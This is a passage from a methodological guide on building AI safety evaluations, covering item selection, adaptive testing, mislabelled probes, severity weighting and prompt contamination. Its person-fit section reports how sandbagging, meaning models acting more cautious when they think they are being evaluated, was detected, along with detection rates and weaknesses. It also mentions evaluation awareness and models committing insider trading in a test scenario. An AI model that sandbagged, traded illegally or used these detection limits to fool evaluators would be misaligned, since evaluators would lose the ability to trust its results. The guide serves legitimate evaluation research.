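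Selecting questions with several models from different developers reduces the unfairness to any one of them. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) started with 2,665 questions about Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. To check the result, the researchers left out each model in turn, selected questions with the other six, and tested the model they had left out. Mid-level models scored close to the average of the six, and stronger models scored above it, as expected.

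They also tested a model that was not used in the selection. Its score fell 13.0 points, from 72.0% on the full set to 59.0% on the selected one, while the seven models' average fell 15.3 points, from 73.2% to 57.9%. The selection may therefore have lowered the seven models' average by about two points more than it lowered the outside model's score. That bias is small, but the check used only one outside model and tested knowledge, not safety.

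An evaluator can also check whether the choice of probes depends on particular models. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) repeated its selection 45 times, leaving out a different pair of models each time. On average, a selected question was chosen again in 90% of the runs for English and 89% for Kiswahili.

Even if hard probes are selected fairly, scores on them can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests whether models can spot grammatical errors in several languages, includes 95% of the candidate items that four or five of its panel models got wrong but only 9% of those that none got wrong. Models that scored near chance on the selected items did well on a set of 541 ordinary ones, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.94 between their verdicts and the right answers. That comparison set was probably easier than a random sample, because it excluded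 items that more than one panel model got wrong.

### Hard probes with wrong labels

A probe can also look hard because its label is wrong. If a request marked as harmful is harmless, careful models may answer it and appear to fail. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the results of 114 models to look for such errors in seven benchmarks. For each item, they fitted one curve on which the strongest models eventually agree with the official answer and another on which those models never do, and flagged the item if the second curve fitted better.

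About 81% of the flagged items had a wrong or debatable label, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95.0% had a wrong label. A simpler method, which ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the official answer, reached 91.5%. GPT-5.4 judged which labels were wrong, so these figures would miss errors it shares with the other models.

Most evaluators can run a simple check for mislabelled probes. For a refusal test, they could list the harmful requests that the best available models answered and the harmless ones that those models declined. Two people should then relabel these requests without seeing the responses. Evaluators should not delete them automatically, because a hard test needs correctly labelled probes that strong models fail.

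### Estimating discrimination with few models

Estimating a probe's discrimination takes many more models than estimating its difficulty. Suppose the results on a probe are random, like coin flips. With four models, the results still have a 19% chance of dividing the models perfectly, with every weaker model failing and every stronger one passing. With ten models, the chance is under 1%. When a probe divides the models perfectly, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit.

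An evaluator who then selects the most discriminating probes will pick many that discriminated well only by chance. This is regression to the mean again, and it explains why the top 25 AdvBench items in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept only 28% of their discrimination on the second half of the models.

Regularising priors, which keep an estimate moderate unless the data strongly favour an extreme value, raised that figure to 68%. The selected items still lost about a third of their apparent discrimination, even with close to 100 models in each half.

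With far fewer models, it is probably safer to assume that all probes have the same discrimination and to estimate only their difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected this assumption on all eight benchmarks with one standard test, but on seven of them the simpler model scored better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter. They attribute that result to the size of the penalty and still recommend estimating each probe's discrimination separately. But they wanted to choose probes by discrimination, which an evaluator with six models can't do reliably.

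Spagliardi and colleagues point out that fitting response curves is most worthwhile when many models will take the same test or when each response is expensive to collect or grade. For a single evaluation or a benchmark with few items, they say running every probe may be better.

### How an adaptive test works

Once evaluators have estimated the difficulties, they can give every model the same fixed set or let a program choose the probes as the test goes on. Adaptive testing comes from educational examinations, and Hofmann and colleagues adapted it for language models. It works as follows:

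1. Start with an estimate of the model's ability, usually 0.
2. Choose the unused probe that gives the most Fisher information at that estimate.
3. Send the probe to the model and grade the response.
4. Estimate the ability again from all the responses so far.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the test has used a set number of probes or the standard error is small enough.

Suppose every probe has a discrimination of 1 and the program uses the prior described earlier, with a standard deviation of 1. The model passes the first probe, which has a difficulty of 0, so the estimate rises to 0.40 and the program picks a probe of about that difficulty. A second pass raises the estimate to 0.74. The model then fails a probe with a difficulty of 0.74, and the estimate falls to 0.45. The steps get smaller as responses accumulate.

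Test length can vary with the model. Hofmann and colleagues tested one model at many points during its training and stopped each test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. This took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through. The method also avoided mislabelled questions, which tend to have low discrimination. In tests of 100 questions from a knowledge benchmark, random selection included an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions and adaptive selection 0.01.

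### How much adaptive selection saves

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted their curves to 75% of the models and tested the method on the other 25%, across 20 random splits. Estimates of the full HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard scores from ten adaptively chosen probes had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random ones. With 25 probes, the advantage fell to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks.

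Spagliardi and colleagues measured how well a small selection of probes reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten new models. The table gives the average rank correlation for equal numbers of adaptive and random probes.

| Benchmark | Probes used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
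| WMDP-Bio | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On HarmBench, random selection did as well as any of the methods based on response curves. This seems to contradict the result from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, but the two studies used different models and different parts of the benchmark, and one measured error in the score while the other measured how the models ranked. Neither result shows that adaptive testing will help with a new set of refusal probes.

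On SafetyBench, adaptive selection did worse than random selection even with 3,000 questions. A fixed selection drawn evenly from four difficulty levels reached 0.91, while a similar one without that rule reached 0.82. Choosing only the most informative questions may therefore have left parts of the difficulty scale poorly covered. On the other benchmarks, drawing evenly across levels made little difference or worsened the results.

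The advantage of adaptive selection shrinks in longer tests partly because a benchmark has a limited number of highly discriminating probes. The program uses them first, and a larger random sample eventually includes many of them too. Fixed selections have a similar limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose 25 probes for each of their three factors, which reduced error relative to random probes by 24% for refusal strictness, 15% for truthfulness and only 3% for contextual harm.

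A fixed set is usually better for comparing two conditions of one model. Both conditions get the same probes, so the evaluator can use a paired test and read the two responses side by side. An adaptive test may give each condition different probes, and it relies on each probe's difficulty staying the same across conditions. If a new system prompt makes the model refuse only medical questions, the old difficulty estimates no longer hold, and the result will depend on how many medical questions the program happens to select. Adaptive testing is more useful for ranking many models or for frequent checks during training.

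### A shorter test has the same ceiling

These methods reduce the number of items needed to run a benchmark, but they don't add harder probes. On Anthropic Red Team, a selection of 51 items can rank the models in nearly the same order as all 1,000. But a model that passes all 1,000 will also pass the 51, and selecting items differently can't show how much harder a request it could handle.

Adaptive selection can help when a benchmark contains hard items whose results are hidden in the average. Hofmann and colleagues followed a model through the last 30% of its training on HellaSwag. Its accuracy on random questions was nearly flat, while the adaptive estimate of its ability kept rising because the benchmark still had questions near the limit of that ability. But a new model that is better than all those used to fit the curves will soon reach questions that none of them could answer. The software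 has assigned all of these roughly the same maximum difficulty, so it can't rank them.

When scores reach a real ceiling, the evaluator has to write harder probes and pilot them. The pilot should include some models that fail the new probes and some that pass, or the evaluator won't know how difficult the probes are.

### Recalibrating and retiring probes

Probes get easier for models as the models improve. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their short tests may not stay informative for future models. But an evaluator who replaces the whole set every year can't tell whether the models became safer or the new probes were easier.

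Testing organisations keep some old questions in each new version so that they can compare results across versions. Suppose 60 of 300 probes stay the same, and their average difficulty was 0.2 in last year's calibration. This year's calibration uses stronger models, but the software again sets the models' average ability to 0, so the same 60 probes now have an average difficulty of −0.6. Adding 0.8 to every new difficulty and ability puts both years on one scale, provided that the spread of abilities is similar. Before making this adjustment, the evaluator should look for shared probes whose difficulty has fallen much more than the others', because these may have appeared in training data.

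The evaluator should also decide in advance when a probe will leave the set. One possible rule is to retire a probe when at least 19 of 20 responses pass in two calibrations in a row. A probe with a true pass rate of 85% has about an 18% chance of meeting that standard once but only about a 3% chance of meeting it twice in a row. The rule should use only calibration results, because dropping probes after seeing the main comparison would let the evaluator choose the result.

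Some researchers apply a rule of this kind to whole benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models, after removing those with unreliable rankings. It excluded four because they were too saturated to separate its models and four because of problems with answer format. Its appendix lists all eight, so readers can check the exclusions.

Each replacement should fill a gap in difficulty and cover the same topic as the probe it replaces. Otherwise, the subjects that models handle most consistently, such as self-harm, will gradually disappear from the set. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items (8%) because every generative model gave the same answer, and a large share of the removed items were safety questions.

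### Dividing up 300 probes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether fine-tuning has made a model more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure. The smallest loss worth detecting is half a unit of ability, and every probe has a discrimination of 1. The table shows one way to divide 300 probes according to the pass rates expected from the pilot.

| Baseline pass rate | Probes | Pass rate after losing half a unit | Extra failures expected | Pass rate after losing two units |
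|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30 | 98.4% | 0.2 | 93.1% |
| 90% | 60 | 84.5% | 3.3 | 54.9% |
| 70% | 90 | 58.6% | 10.3 | 24.0% |
| 50% | 75 | 37.8% | 9.2 | 11.9% |
| 30% | 30 | 20.6% | 2.8 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 15 | 6.3% | 0.6 | 1.5% |

Altogether, the smaller loss would produce about 26 extra failures and lower the overall pass rate from 65% to 56%. Nearly three-quarters of those failures would come from the 165 probes at the 70% and 50% levels. The developer expects a loss, so the set has more probes above 50% than below it. To look for an improvement, the developer would reverse that balance.

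With one response per probe in each condition, this set has about a 73% chance of detecting the half-unit loss. Two responses per probe raise the chance to about 95%, if the loss is the same on every probe. With one response per probe, the chance of detection would be about 86% if all 300 probes were at the 50% level and about 10% if all 300 were textbook probes at 99%.

The wider spread sacrifices some statistical power but measures larger changes better. After a loss of two units, the probes that started at 50% are close to the floor, but those that started at 90% can still fall a long way. The developer can also convert each row to logits and check whether the loss is similar across levels. The 45 hardest probes contribute little now but may become the most informative for the next model.

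A refusal test would also need harmless requests. The developer could split each row evenly between harmful and harmless requests, but would then need about twice as many responses per probe to have the same chance of detecting a half-unit change in either group.

Finding enough probes for the middle rows may take the most work. If only about 5% of candidates fall there, as in Larsen's study, a developer would need about 3,300 candidates to find 165 probes for the 70% and 50% levels. Ladders should require fewer candidates, because the developer can add rungs near the boundary.

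## What obvious prompts still measure

The plan for 300 probes keeps 30 with an expected pass rate of 99%. A half-unit loss of ability would add only about 0.2 failures among those 30, but they are still worth running, mainly because some failures would do too much harm to accept even once.

### Rare failures that do great harm

A pass rate gives every failure the same weight, whether the model has explained how to make a bomb or reproduced song lyrics. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in their review distinguish between levels of severity. Of those, 14 justify their levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on the judgement of their authors or a language model, or give no reason.

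The review proposes estimating risk as

expected harm = failure rate × prevalence × severity

where prevalence is how often the situation arises in real use and severity is the harm that each failure does. Most benchmarks report only the failure rate.

Suppose one conversation in 100 contains an ambiguous request and one in 10,000 contains a plainly dangerous one. Fine-tuning raises the failure rate by 10 percentage points on the ambiguous requests and by 0.1 points on the dangerous ones. In a million conversations, that means 1,000 extra failures on ambiguous requests and 0.1 on dangerous ones. The smaller increase does more total harm if each failure on a dangerous request is more than 10,000 times as harmful as a failure on an ambiguous one.

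Differences of that size are plausible, since harm can vary almost as much within a single category. In the US copyright damages data that Yu and colleagues use, the typical award is about $32,000, and awards within two standard deviations of it range from about $345 to $2.9 million. They combine the typical award with rough figures for failures, jailbreaks, lawsuits and traffic to estimate that a platform with 1,000 daily users would face costs of around $10,000 a year.

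This estimate is meant only as an order-of-magnitude illustration, but it probably understates the expected cost, because a few very large awards raise the average far above the typical award. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution, the average is about 13 times the typical award, and the same calculation gives an expected cost of more than $100,000.

Prevalence can also change which failures matter most. On AIR-Bench 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet refused 82.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.7% of requests about violence or extremism. Yu and colleagues multiplied the failure rates by how often each kind of content appeared in a collection of real conversations. They estimated that about 10 in every 1,000 queries would produce a harmful response involving sexual content, and 1.2 would produce one involving violence or extremism.

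The same calculation gives zero for self-harm, because the model refused every such request. But the set probably contained 90 requests, since the self-harm refusal rates for the 20 models in the comparison are all multiples of 1/90. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could then be above 3%.

Evaluators rarely have good figures for severity or prevalence, but they can list the requests a model should always refuse, report failures on them separately from the average score, and investigate each one. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) contains 100 prompts of this kind and found critical weaknesses in several of the 15 models it tested. Newer models do much better on it, but developers still have to check each new version.

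One failure in 100 doesn't show that the failure rate is 1%, because a model with a true rate of 0.1% would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once. The evaluator should send the failed prompt many more times and read the response to see how much harm it could do. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, grades failures on a four-level scale that combines the severity of the content with the likelihood of real harm. It found that models trained to give a safe, partial answer instead of a flat refusal failed less severely, an improvement that a pass rate would not have shown.

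Some obvious prompts test for failures that usually do little harm, such as agreeing that Lyon is the capital of France, while some borderline requests are very dangerous. Evaluators should therefore record severity separately from difficulty and keep the most dangerous requests in the test, however easy they are to refuse.

### Failing easy probes while passing harder ones

Textbook probes can also reveal an unusual pattern of failures. Suppose two models each take five easy probes and five hard ones. Model A passes all the easy probes and fails all the hard ones. Model B fails one easy probe and passes only one hard one. Both models pass five probes, so if every probe has the same discrimination, they get the same estimated ability.

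Model B's exact pattern of responses is nevertheless about 400 times less likely than model A's, assuming an ability of 0, a discrimination of 1, and difficulties of −3 for the easy probes and 3 for the hard ones. With those values, a model would pass each easy probe about 95% of the time and each hard one about 5% of the time.

A *person-fit* statistic measures how surprising a set of responses is. The software estimates the model's ability, uses the response curves to calculate how likely its passes and failures were, and compares that likelihood with what is normal for a model of that ability. A very low value means the model failed probes it was expected to pass, passed probes it was expected to fail, or both. In human testing, this can be a sign of cheating or careless answers.

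Checking a model's results for surprising patterns of passes and failures requires probes of varied difficulty. If the model has a 50% chance of passing each probe, all patterns are equally likely, so none can be surprising. An evaluator who keeps only probes that the model passes about half the time therefore loses this check.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether person-fit could detect sandbagging, which in their study means acting more cautiously during an evaluation than in ordinary use. They used 196 harmful requests from HarmBench and a system prompt that told the model it was in an evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. They flagged a run if its person-fit value fell within the lowest 10% of values from 171 ordinary models, which set the false-alarm rate at 10%.

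| Where the model was told to be cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm (targeted) | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared (triggered) | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| On every request (uniform) | 11 of 31 (35%) |

A model with targeted caution shows an unlikely combination of refusing difficult requests in one category and answering easier ones in others. A model that becomes more cautious everywhere mostly looks like an ordinary model with higher ability. To detect this uniform sandbagging, the researchers re-estimated each model's ability from 40 probes and compared the result with its earlier estimate. This caught 84% of the uniform runs, in which ability had risen by a median of 1.69 units. Together, the two tests caught 94% to 97% of runs in every group.

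Those rates come from small samples. Even if the 31 targeted runs were independent, their 95% confidence interval would be roughly 75% to 97%. The combined tests must also have a false-alarm rate of at least 10%, because they include every false alarm from person-fit. The comparison with past ability works only if the evaluator has an earlier result from a test the model did not sandbag, because a model that had sandbagged from its first test would show no change.

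The more important limitation is that the researchers prompted the models to behave this way rather than training them to. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model trained to deceive evaluators may be harder to catch. Such a model might, for example, adjust its responses across categories to resemble those of an ordinary, more cautious model.

A flag is also weak evidence by itself. If 10 of 200 models were sandbagging selectively, person-fit would catch about 9 but also flag about 19 honest models. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), which applied person-fit to medical exam questions, found that weak models were especially likely to produce unusual patterns. Such patterns could also come from wrong labels or from a developer making a model unusually strict about one subject. An evaluator who sees a flag should read the surprising responses and repeat those probes before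 suspecting deception.

### Measuring how far a model has fallen

A small loss of ability barely changes a model's score on textbook probes, but a very large loss affects that score more than the score on near-boundary probes. The table uses the difficulties (−3 and 3.5) and discrimination (1) from the earlier worked example, but shows much larger drops in ability.

| Ability θ | Textbook pass rate | Near-boundary pass rate |
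|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.9% | 62.2% |
| 0 | 95.3% | 2.9% |
| −2 | 73.1% | 0.4% |
| −4 | 26.9% | 0.06% |

The near-boundary set gives the clearer warning when ability falls from 4 to 0, but at 0 its score is already close to the floor. A developer who used only those probes could tell from a near-zero score that something had gone badly wrong, but not how badly. The model complies with about one in 20 of the plainly dangerous requests at an ability of 0, and with nearly three-quarters of them at −4.

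By the usual formula for 80% power, about 15 textbook probes per condition are enough to distinguish an ability of −2 from one of −4. The same comparison would take about 2,900 near-boundary probes per condition. The difference matters when a developer compares two models that have both lost most of their safeguards, or checks whether a repair has partly worked.

Software developers keep easy tests for a similar reason. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, recommends regression tests that an agent should pass nearly 100% of the time, so that a drop in the pass rate signals a fault. It also suggests that tests of new abilities can "graduate" into this group once agents pass them reliably. The guide is mainly about whether agents complete their tasks, but a safety evaluator could also keep probes that have become too easy for the main set as regression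 tests.

Obvious prompts should cover every important category of harm, because a safety system may fail in only one. *AEGIS* (2024) tested safety filters on the prompts from *SimpleSafetyTests* and argued that a good filter should flag close to 100% of them as dangerous. One filter, Llama Guard, marked as many as 25% of the prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders as safe. A set of near-boundary prompts might contain few on those subjects.

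The set should also include plainly harmless requests, such as how to boil an egg, to expose a model that has started refusing everything or producing nonsense.

### When the model may know the prompt

A high score on textbook probes is less reassuring if the model has seen them before. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of the benchmarks in their review use fixed datasets, and they warn that models may encounter test questions in training. A model could learn to refuse a well-known prompt without becoming more cautious about similar requests. It might also recognise that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cites growing evaluation awareness as one reason to interpret its sabotage results cautiously.

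Familiarity could also make a model look worse. In *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, Henselmans and Libert (2026) studied a scenario that other researchers had published in November 2023, in which a model has the chance to commit insider trading. They wrote 200 versions with the same meaning, half close to the original in length and the rest much shorter or longer. They gave each model every version 100 times.

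Claude Sonnet 4 never broke the law with any version of the prompt. Qwen 3 broke it in about 31% of runs with the published prompt, but almost never with the much shorter or longer ones. Llama 3.3 broke it in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt and almost never with the much shorter ones. Its results on the other versions varied widely. Henselmans and Libert suggest that exposure to the published prompt in training may have created a narrow blind spot around it.

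Other results in the study make that explanation doubtful. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, the fuller account by the research group Aithos, reports that Claude Haiku 3 also did worst around the published prompt, although that prompt should not have been in its training data. Aithos suggests that the original wording may simply be very good at provoking insider trading. That would be unsurprising, because researchers are more likely to publish a scenario that produces the behaviour they are studying. Rewriting the prompt would then tend to lower the violation rate even if no model had seen the original.

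Qwen 3 broke the law about as often with rewordings of similar length as with the original prompt, which also suggests that something other than recognition of the exact text explains its results. The prompt's length, or the details that a much shorter version leaves out, may have mattered more. Wording can also have large effects. *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), an earlier study of the same scenario, found that superficial changes moved three models from no violations to rates of 70% to 88%. With that much variation, one version can easily stand out by chance.

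The study is therefore good evidence that a single published prompt can misrepresent how a model handles the same situation when it is worded differently, but weak evidence that publication caused the difference. The 200 versions all describe one scenario, so they can't show whether other published prompts behave the same way. Llama 3.3 also failed the scenario most of the time, so it was far from a textbook probe for that model. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the published prompt in its data and one without, and compare them on many scenarios.

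Until someone does this, an evaluator can write several private rewordings of each public probe and compare the results. If a model passes all 200 public probes but fails 12 of 200 private rewordings (one per probe), the difference is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The evaluator should then check the other rewordings, because the first ones may have been harder by accident. If the model still does better on the public versions than on most of their rewordings across many unrelated subjects, it has probably learned the prompts, and its score on them is weak evidence of how it would treat a new request.
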